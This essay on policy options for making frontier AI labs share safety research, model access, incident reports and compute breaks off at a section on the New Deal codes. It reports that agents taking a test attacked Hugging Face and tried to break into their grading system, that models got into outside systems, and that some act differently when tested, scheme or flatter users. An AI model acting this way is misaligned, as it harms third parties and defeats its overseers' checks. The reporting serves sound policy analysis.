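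A government would also have to decide how close the joint work should be to the labs' main business. The chip consortia worked best on research far from members' products, such as crystals, production equipment or the distant future of computing. Some AI safety work is similarly removed from the labs' products, including developing standard formats for tests and building secure facilities to run them. But many important safety problems concern how labs train their newest models, and there the labs would behave more like Fujitsu did with its existing product. A government can order a lab to send ten researchers to a joint project, but it will have trouble telling whether they are the ones who know most.

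### Would the members have done well anyway?

Joining these consortia was voluntary, and strong companies were more likely to join. If members later patented more or earned higher profits, the consortium may not have been the reason. Governments also tend to sponsor research in promising fields. In Branstetter and Sakakibara's data, companies that stayed out also patented more in a consortium's field after it began. They might have learned from the consortium's results, or patenting in the field might have grown anyway.

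It is even harder to say what caused the American chip industry's recovery. A speaker at a National Academies meeting credited Sematech with improving manufacturing without weakening competition among its members. But Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar had fallen sharply, the United States had negotiated a trade agreement with Japan, and demand had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. They tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join by comparing each company with its own past and by using company size to predict membership, though size was of little help.

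Members kept paying for Sematech after 1996, which is stronger evidence because companies rarely pay for something useless for long. But the least satisfied members had already left, and the decision of those who stayed shows only that Sematech was valuable to them, not that the public got its money's worth from the earlier subsidies.

Selection is an even bigger problem when using these results to predict what compulsion would achieve. Companies that joined a consortium expected to benefit, and members of Sematech could leave with two years' notice if they didn't. A mandate would also cover labs that expected to lose. The gain of about 5 percent among Japanese volunteers may therefore overstate what labs would gain under a mandate. But a mandate could also bring in a leading lab that would never have volunteered, and even a small part of its knowledge might help the other labs more than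 everything they could teach one another.

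## How much research and model access can a lab give a rival without losing its lead?

A leading lab is usually least willing to share the knowledge that would help other labs most. But safety work and model access both vary widely in how much they reveal.

### What each kind of finding reveals

A rough ranking of safety knowledge, starting with what is cheapest to share, looks like this:

| Kind of knowledge | What a competitor learns | Likely cost to the lab's lead |
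|---|---|---|
| **Threat information** | Who is attacking AI models, and how | Almost none |
| **Incident reports** | What went wrong, and a little about how the lab runs its systems | Small |
| **Evaluation methods** | What the lab tests for, and how | Small to moderate |
| **Test results on unreleased models** | How good the lab's next product is | Large until release, then small |
| **Training methods that improve behaviour** | How to build a better product | Large and lasting |

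Threat information is mostly about outsiders, while incident reports reveal somewhat more about the lab itself. A lab's main worry about sharing incident reports is probably legal, because a frank account of an accident written for competitors may also become evidence for a plaintiff. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

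Anthropic already gives away some of its evaluation methods. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) mentions three sets of test materials that the company was preparing for other developers. One is an AI agent that tests how a model behaves in invented situations. Another lab could use such a tool to find faults in its own model, but it could also use the results to decide how to train the next one.

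Test results on an unreleased model quickly lose their value to competitors once the model is on sale and anyone can test it. A law could therefore let a lab send its results to the government immediately and to competitors only on release. However, competitors would then learn late about any danger that appeared while the lab was using the model in-house.

### Why safety and capability overlap

A lab that shares its training methods can give up some of its lead, because the same improvement often makes a model both safer and more useful. OpenAI (2025) found an example when it tested Anthropic's Claude models on difficult factual questions without web search. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more answers. A training method that helped a model distinguish questions it can answer correctly from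 those it can't would reduce both unnecessary refusals and made-up answers. Safety researchers would class this as honesty research, but it would also produce more reliable answers that customers would pay for.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are another example. OpenAI found that they generally did best in its own safety tests and Anthropic's, and concluded that reasoning helps with both capability and alignment (how well a system acts as its developers intend). An order to share whatever makes models behave better could therefore oblige a lab to explain how it trains them to reason. However, Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning turned on in tests for scheming, which is when a model covertly works against its developers or users.

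This makes "safety research" hard to define in law. If the definition covered every method that improves a model's behaviour, a leading lab would have to teach its competitors how to build better products. If it excluded methods that also make a model more useful, the lab could withhold almost any valuable result by calling it a capability finding.

Competition over safety makes it harder for a lab to share research without losing its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. If it succeeds, a better safety method becomes a commercial advantage even when it doesn't otherwise improve the product. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that other companies can adopt safety innovations once a lab publishes them, and that a lab known for responsible practices attracts better recruits. But a lab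 that publishes because the law requires it would presumably get less credit, so an order could weaken one of the few commercial reasons to share.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is more optimistic. Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers drafted this set of research priorities, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing results even with competitors, because some safety advances give a company hardly any edge. Examples include risk evaluations, standards for managing risk, ways of verifying claims, and thresholds at which a danger requires action. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but collaborate on safety information and standards.

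These examples are ways of measuring or managing danger, not of training models. The *Singapore Consensus* is therefore compatible with the view that training methods are too valuable to give away. It also suggests that labs would resist an order least if it covered only research on measuring or managing danger. Such an order could still be useful, because some labs might otherwise use their rivals' research without sharing their own.

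### What the labs already tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum has a formal arrangement for sharing some of the less sensitive kinds of knowledge. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Musk's AI company was not among them. All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent a year working out the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing under the agreement is voluntary.

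The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members can share under the agreement. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer networks or act on its own.

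Members have used the agreement, but how much is unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The commenter expects labs to be more willing to share sensitive research privately with each other than to publish it, partly because they would worry less about bad publicity.

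The best-known use of the Forum protects its members' commercial lead. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies distilling their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a secondhand account that cites Bloomberg. Each lab gains if the others stop a foreign competitor from copying American models, so this is weak evidence that a lab would share a finding that mainly helped the other labs.

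In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal frameworks and protections for sharing. These measures, like an antitrust exemption, would let a lab share its most valuable findings but would not give it an incentive to do so.

### Four levels of access to a model

Model access also has cheap and expensive forms:

| Access | What a tester learns | What a competitor could take | What theft would cost |
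|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary queries** | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | Answers to use in training its own model | Little more than a customer account would |
| **Queries with safeguards relaxed** | What the model does when outside filters don't intervene | The same, plus answers that the filters would have blocked | Outsiders could get dangerous help until the owner cut them off |
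| **Inspection of internals** | How training shaped the model, and whether it hides bad behaviour | Training methods and choices of data | The lab would permanently lose those secrets |
| **Possession of weights** | All that queries show, plus the model's inner workings, without the owner's help | The whole model | The owner could never get the model back under control |

Refusing to let competitors test a public model would do little to prevent distillation, because they can often buy ordinary queries. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* claims that a distilled model could reach 80 to 90 percent of the original's performance, but it gives no evidence for the figure. A lab can reduce the risk by limiting how many queries a tester sends and checking what the queries are about.

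Relaxing safeguards helps a tester because many of a product's protections are filters outside the model. If a filter blocks a request, the tester can't tell what the model would have done. A competitor gains little commercially from the extra answers, since few customers want instructions for making a weapon. The larger danger is that someone steals the tester's login.

A tester may need to inspect a model's internals because the good behaviour it shows in response to test queries might disappear in ordinary use. Earlier research by OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research found that models can behave differently when they detect a test, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. By also examining training records and checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), the tester could find out whether the lab had accidentally rewarded deception.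 But a competitor could learn from the same records how the lab achieved its latest improvement.

A tester can inspect a model on the owner's computers, so the weights don't have to leave the building. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for research into secure facilities that would allow thorough testing while preventing theft. Each additional company that holds the weights gives thieves another target. Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance per year of stealing a model from any one company, and the risks are independent. If five companies hold the weights, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent. A theft would also put the public at risk, because whoever stole the model could remove its safeguards.

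### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models in June and early July 2025 show how much rivals can learn from queries alone. Each company ran its own tests on the other's public models through an API, the connection outside software uses to send queries, and relaxed some of the filters around its own models. They published their results on 27 August.

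Anthropic ran the same tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the largest test, a version of Claude played users and employers in long, invented situations. Overall, Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users cause harm. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. In a different test, the Claude models were better at secretly completing a harmful task, mostly because they were more capable with the tools Anthropic had set up.

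OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini. On tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of bad behaviour. Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

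The exercise covered only released models, so it excluded GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

Anthropic also couldn't run tests that required a model's private reasoning text, yet OpenAI quotes passages of Claude's reasoning in its report. The exchange may therefore have given OpenAI a better view of Claude than Anthropic had of OpenAI's models, even though its terms looked equal. A law that required "reciprocal access" would have to specify whether this includes reasoning text, which is valuable for testing and probably for distillation too.

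Neither company seems to have risked much of its lead. In Anthropic's largest test, the misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations in which the tested model replied 16 times and 250 in which it replied 40 times. If those figures are per model, Anthropic collected about 26,000 replies from each one. But the conversations grew out of only 250 starting instructions, many of them deliberately strange, so they would be poor training data for a general product.

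Even so, the companies didn't fully trust each other. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models over alleged misuse, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (Gülen, 2025). *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that an OpenAI co-founder still called for labs to test their rivals' models.

Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing. They take a lot of organising and often require expertise in using someone else's models. Bowman and colleagues thought that publishing test materials could reach more developers with less effort. That preference is reasonable, but publication doesn't help when getting the important evidence requires access to an unreleased model.

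### Letting a neutral body look instead

A lab can give a neutral body more access than it can give a competitor, because the neutral body has no model to sell. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier lab give a permanent team of outside evaluators "employee-like access". They would check whether the lab followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that voluntary standards would work better if embedded evaluators could verify them.

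Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The external auditors promised in the White House accord are a weaker version of the same idea. In November, Amodei proposed that federal law require embedded evaluators.

Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit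 that evaluates frontier models. It said the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training.

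The terms give Apollo less access than an employee has. Apollo can query checkpoints and see relevant code, data and training results, but OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because providing it isn't technically feasible. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

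Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's pledge. One safety researcher complained that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz later writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are not giving the full access they promised, partly because even a well-meaning lab has intellectual property to hide.

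If OpenAI won't show certain things to a small research organisation, it would surely resist showing them to Anthropic or Google. A government that wants a lab's internals inspected would therefore do better to require access for a neutral body. This would also take fewer arrangements, because five labs that each tested the other four would need 20 sets of access rights, while one neutral body would need only five.

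But a neutral evaluator doesn't make labs cooperate unless it can pass on what it learns. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might notice that both have the same problem, or that one has solved it. The law could require evaluators to warn other labs about serious dangers without revealing how the affected lab trained its model. Labs might then share less with evaluators, so the duty should probably cover only warnings.

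Neutral bodies also have less money and often less expertise than the labs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes unresolved questions about who should pay them and whom they should report to. Better access won't solve every problem either. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, says that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

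The government could combine the two approaches by having labs contribute their best tests and letting a neutral body run them on unreleased models. Each lab would learn whether its tests worked without seeing a competitor's training records or exact scores. OpenAI suggested something similar after the 2025 exercise, saying that independent bodies such as CAISI and its British counterpart could help standardise the software for running tests.

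### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to. According to Amodei, the agents acted as a group and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he saw the incident as a warning of what more capable agents could do.

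The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

Competitors could learn a lot from these reports, but no known law required OpenAI to tell them anything. An ordinary incident-reporting law would not have required it either, since incident reports usually go only to an authority, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

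If a law had required OpenAI to inform the other frontier labs within 72 hours of identifying its agents, those labs would have had a first notice by 23 July, 34 days before the detailed reports. They could have used that time to check whether their own test environments were sealed off and whether anyone was watching the agents inside them. The gain might have been smaller, because OpenAI may have warned some labs privately through the Forum, which doesn't publish what its members share.

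The law could also have required disclosure of details too dangerous to publish, and answers to other labs' questions. This would have been useful to more than one company. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that in incidents going back to April, its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

If Anthropic had known about those incidents in the spring and been required to report them, OpenAI might have checked its own tests before July. But a lab can't report what it hasn't noticed, so requiring labs to search the records of past tests for such incidents might do more good than a shorter reporting deadline.

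The law would have to cover models that a lab is still developing or using only in-house. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. A legal duty that began at release would also have started too late.

Congress would also have to decide how serious an incident must be before a lab has to give notice of it. If California's count of 80 incidents at OpenAI is right, a broad duty could have produced dozens of notices from one company. Labs might be more candid if plaintiffs couldn't use the notices in court, but a lab shouldn't be able to protect evidence of negligence by putting it in a notice. Congress could protect the notice but leave the underlying records available to a court.

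### Skills that don't fit in a file

A lab can hand over every document it has and still keep much of its knowledge, because much of it is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully write it down. Researchers learn from experience which odd results are important, which settings usually cause trouble, and when to distrust a good score. Among chipmakers at Sematech, technology likewise spread most easily through personal contact.

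In the 2025 cross-evaluation, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with tools it had built and tuned for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using the tools in about 6 percent of all conversations. Bowman and colleagues blamed their own set-up almost entirely, and warned that the errors made the most complicated tests harder to interpret. A company working from a reluctant competitor's files will probably have more trouble with unfamiliar models than a leading lab had when both sides cooperated willingly.

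Suppose a government orders a lab to give a competitor its test for deception. The lab sends the code and a manual but doesn't mention that the test gives misleading results unless the user changes a certain setting. The competitor runs the test, finds no deception, and can't easily tell whether its model is honest or the test isn't working. An official who compared the delivery with the order would find nothing missing.

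The sender might have left out the setting on purpose, or its engineers might have been so used to changing it that they forgot to write it down. This makes grudging compliance hard to punish, because the official would have to prove that someone knew about the setting and chose not to mention it. Withheld research findings are already hard to detect, and withheld advice would be even harder.

A government could require people to explain their work in person, but it can't easily make them speak freely. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Either way, an engineer who has heard about the dismissals may answer only the question asked,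 and would probably be even more careful with a competitor.

One partial remedy is to judge the sharing by its result. Both labs could run the test on the same public model, and the sender would have to keep helping until the recipient got roughly the same score. An official could check this without understanding every setting, and the sender would have a reason to disclose even the awkward settings. But this method works only for tests that already exist. If an experienced researcher has a good idea of what could go wrong next and keeps it to herself, no score would show it.

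## Could a government pool the labs' compute?

Compute is easier to monitor than ideas, because an official can count chips but may never find out that an engineer has kept a good idea to herself. Rival labs also already share computing power for money. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, agreed in May to rent about 325,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Weeks later, it agreed to rent about 110,000 to Google for $920 million a month.

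The labs therefore know how to pool their compute. A government that wanted them to do so would still have to settle who gets the machines, who pays, and whether the work done on them would make AI any safer.

### Four kinds of pool

Proposals to pool compute can mean quite different things:

| Design | Who decides | Who pays | What a lab gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public cluster** | A science agency chooses the projects | Taxpayers, and companies that donate | Only what it offers |
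| **Levy for safety work** | Congress sets the share, and a safety body chooses the projects | The lab or the site's owner, unless the state reimburses them | A fixed share of its compute |
| **Government allocation** | Officials decide who gets chips or data-centre time | Usually whoever receives them | Control over how fast it can grow |
| **Shared training facility** | A joint board or the government | The members, the state or both | Some independence, and most of its secrets if the labs train one model together |

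A leading lab has less to fear from a levy than from an order to share research. If every lab loses 5 percent of its compute, their ranking stays the same, and each is delayed only briefly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a lab's own compute grows that fast, losing 5 percent sets it back about 16 days (7 × log₂(1/0.95) months), and a competitor not subject to the levy would gain that much time on it.

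Allocating compute would give officials much more influence over which labs win. They would probably use the allocation power in the Defense Production Act (DPA), and distributing new chips would be less disruptive than reassigning machines already in use. But demand for AI compute exceeds supply, and a large data centre can take years to build. A lab that had quarrelled with the administration, as Anthropic did in 2026, would worry about its place in the queue for chips.

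In a shared facility, each lab could train its own model. OpenAI and Microsoft both already use Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. If the labs instead trained one model together, they would have to pool their data and training methods, the knowledge they are least willing to share.

Barnett and Scher think a national project to race ahead in AI would make safeguards easier to apply and keep the risk of misuse low, but they rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high. A facility that trained models only for safety tests would avoid some of that danger, but its members would presumably keep racing outside it.

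### What public programmes have

The main American public programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire two years later, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the agency's research infrastructure. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. The partners take part voluntarily and include Nvidia, Microsoft and frontier labs such as OpenAI.

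NAIRR's new operations centre will coordinate what public and private partners contribute but won't acquire machines of its own, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026). That money pays for the centre, not for chips, so NAIRR's capacity depends on what its partners are willing to offer.

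California is planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, provides for a consortium to design it and report by 1 January 2027, but not for buying any machines.

By late 2025, EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers, had chosen 19 "AI factories", which offer computing time and technical help to researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. One of its machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU also wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and expects public and private investors to share the cost.

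None of these programmes is known to have taken compute from a private lab against its will. They show that governments can buy compute or attract donations, but not how a lab would respond to a levy on its compute.

### Five percent of Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that SpaceX's newest data centre, in Memphis, has 946 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. It was the largest AI data centre Epoch tracked until Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, overtook it with about 1,037 megawatts. A 5 percent levy on Colossus 2 would reserve about 47 megawatts.

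We can convert this into a number of chips using the site's building history. Epoch lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GPUs, a second of the same size, and an expansion of at least 220,000, for a total of about 440,000 or more. We take the rent per GPU from SpaceX's two deals. Anthropic's original price works out to about $46,000 per GPU per year, and Google's to about $100,000.

| | Whole site | 5 percent |
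|---|---|---|
| **Power** | 946 MW | 47 MW |
| **GPUs** | 440,000 | 22,000 |
| **H100-equivalents** | 1,112,000 | 56,000 |
| **Capital cost** | $35.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| **Yearly rent at Anthropic's price** | $20 billion | $1.0 billion |
| **Yearly rent at Google's price** | $44 billion | $2.2 billion |

An H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, an older chip. Anthropic's deal included many older GPUs from another site, Colossus 1, so the higher price may be the better guide. At that price, a year's rent would exceed the cost of building the site. SpaceX can charge this much because customers want machines immediately. A government that could wait would probably save money by building its own site, although it would also have to pay for electricity and staff.

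The levy would be large compared with public computing resources. JUPITER's chips are the same generation as the H100, so the reserved part of Colossus 2 would have more than twice JUPITER's computing power. If NAIRR received all 22,000 GPUs and divided them equally among 800 projects, each project would have about 27 for the whole year.

It would be modest by the labs' standards. The reserved part would have more than half the computing power of the leading data centres of mid-2024. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest training run in about late 2027 will use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 45 times as much as the reserved part. Safety researchers could run many tests on 22,000 GPUs, but they couldn't repeat a frontier training run to see what went wrong.

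### Why slices don't make a cluster

The first technical obstacle is that labs use different chips. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and that the software distributing the work among them took "years of significant investment to build". A pool of several labs' machines would have a similar mix of chips but would start without that software. Engineers might have to adapt a safety test written for Google's chips before it ran properly on Amazon's.

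Large training runs also need closely connected machines. Thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so one slow chip or connection can hold up the rest. SpaceX apparently had this problem with Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the site had an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations. SpaceX also had delays connecting the site to two others more than ten miles away.

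According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to run models, not to train them. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk as giving a more flattering reason for the rental, saying he was willing to lease the site because training had already moved to Colossus 2. Even so, if one company struggled to connect its own data centres, a government is unlikely to build a good training cluster from parts of ten companies' data centres.

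This matters less for most safety tests, because testers usually run a finished model. They can run separate copies on separate groups of chips that don't have to exchange much data. A levy could therefore collect scattered capacity for testing, but a shared training facility would need its own site.

Security between tenants is harder. Cloud companies routinely rent to competing customers and keep their work apart with access controls, encryption and sometimes separate hardware. But a mistake could expose a frontier lab's entire model. The most cautious arrangement would give each tenant its own racks and network, which would make it harder to lend idle chips to another tenant.

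Running safety tests in the pool would add another risk. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. A pool that hosted similar tests would put agents that might try to escape in the same building as other labs' models, so the operator would have to isolate the safety work at least as carefully as the commercial work.

Compute suppliers can also learn about the labs that rent from them without seeing any model weights. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that suppliers who are also its competitors may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute. Anthropic would probably worry less about a public operator with no model to sell.

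### Long contracts and other companies' machines

Much of the labs' compute belongs to other companies. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas. Google and Meta mostly use their own data centres. Congress would have to decide whether the owner or the user owes the levy.

If the machines' owner owed the levy, Amazon might take the capacity out of Anthropic's share or charge more for the rest. If the user owed it, a lab's contract might not let it give outsiders access to the machines. A levy on both could take the same 5 percent twice. The levy would be especially awkward to apply at Colossus 2, because Epoch lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users there.

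A badly designed levy on compute would be expensive because of the labs' existing contracts. Forlini reports that Anthropic's run for one to 20 years. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. If a levy took 5 percent of that capacity and left the contracts unchanged, Anthropic would owe $13.8 billion for capacity that went to others.

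Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are more flexible. They have grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, but IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Firmer terms would suit a safety programme better. Musk has also said SpaceX reserves the right to reclaim its compute from a customer whose AI harms humanity, and Willison suspects Musk would decide what counts as harm.

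Requiring labs to give up computing time also raises a constitutional problem. It looks much like the surrender of raisins that the Supreme Court treated as a taking in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. No court has decided whether reserving time on a chip is the same kind of taking, but a lab's lawyers would certainly argue that it is.

Congress could avoid much of this trouble by collecting money instead of machine time. It could charge each large user 5 percent of its spending on compute and let a safety body rent what it needed. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so if its spending stayed at that level, it would pay about $1.1 billion a year. The safety body could choose suitable chips in one place, and nobody would have to rewrite a contract. Companies seem willing to sell to the government, since SpaceX was reportedly in talks in July to provide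 the Pentagon with data-centre capacity.

In a shortage, however, the safety body would have to bid against the labs and might get few chips even with plenty of money. It could ask for a priority order under the DPA, and such an order is easier to defend legally when the company already rents out compute.

### What an inspector can see

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size without the owner's help, and more accurately than they could estimate a safety team's unpublished findings. Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits, company statements and the cooling equipment visible from above. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. On that basis, 5 percent of Colossus 2 could be anywhere from 34 to 66 megawatts, although the site's chip count rests partly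 on SpaceX's own filing.

Barnett and Scher make a similar point about training. It is fairly visible now because a frontier model requires many thousands of advanced chips, but they caution that a government could lose this advantage if labs learned to train dangerous models on far less hardware.

A site's size is also a poor guide to how it is used. Epoch's figures show how much power a site can draw, not how much it is drawing, and one site can run many jobs for several customers. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder even to find. An inspector enforcing a levy would need the operator's meter readings and records of each job.

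A reluctant lab could still undermine the scheme by offering its oldest chips or interrupting the safety work whenever it was busy. If the quota were set in chips, the owner of Colossus 2 could meet it with 22,000 H100s from elsewhere and deliver only about 40 percent of the intended computing power. The law should therefore set the quota in terms of performance and require the machines to be available for a minimum share of the time.

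The government would find it hardest to check the purpose of the work, because a lab that chose its own projects could relabel product research as safety work. Having an outside body choose the projects would prevent most of this.

### Would more compute make AI safer?

The most serious objection to all these designs is that chips are useless without models to run on them and people who know what to look for. How far this is true depends on the kind of safety research.

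Some safety research needs little from the labs. Researchers can download and study models whose developers have published the weights. They can also train small models to behave deceptively and see whether a new test detects the deception. Compute may well be what they lack for this work. NAIRR's 800 projects suggest that plenty of researchers outside the labs want more of it, though the programme covers much more than safety.

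The objection is stronger for the labs' own models. A researcher with 22,000 GPUs can't run an unreleased Claude or GPT model without its weights. If she can only send queries, the lab's machines do most of the computing and her GPUs are largely unused. To find out how training produced a dangerous behaviour, she would need training records and checkpoints, and probably help from the people who trained the model.

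An evaluation group would also run short of staff long before it ran short of chips. If a group of 50 researchers received everything that a levy on Colossus 2 would yield, each researcher would have 440 GPUs, which would cost between $20 million and $44 million a year to rent. The group couldn't easily hire hundreds more researchers away from the labs, so it would do better with a tenth of the chips and some of the savings to spend on salaries. NSF also seems to think chips aren't enough, because it wants NAIRR's operations centre to combine computing with data, models, tools and training for users.

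A levy would therefore probably do most for safety if the compute stayed where it was. Each lab could reserve time on its own machines for embedded evaluators to test its unreleased models. The lab would keep its weights, its software would already work on those chips, and nobody would need to connect different companies' data centres. Five percent might be far more than the evaluators could use, so Congress could start with less. But this arrangement would only require labs to provide compute to a neutral body, not to help each other, unless the evaluators also ran tests contributed by competitors or warned other labs about what they found.

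## What keeps an enforced arrangement together among rivals?

A law that makes labs share tests or set aside compute for evaluators is of little use if the labs start ignoring it after a year. In 1933 the US Congress gave legal force to agreements among competitors in hundreds of industries, and within a year companies were widely ignoring them. By contrast, in 1979 the companies that ran American nuclear power plants set up a body to inspect one another, and every US utility with a nuclear plant still belonged to it in April 2026, according to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

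### The New Deal codes

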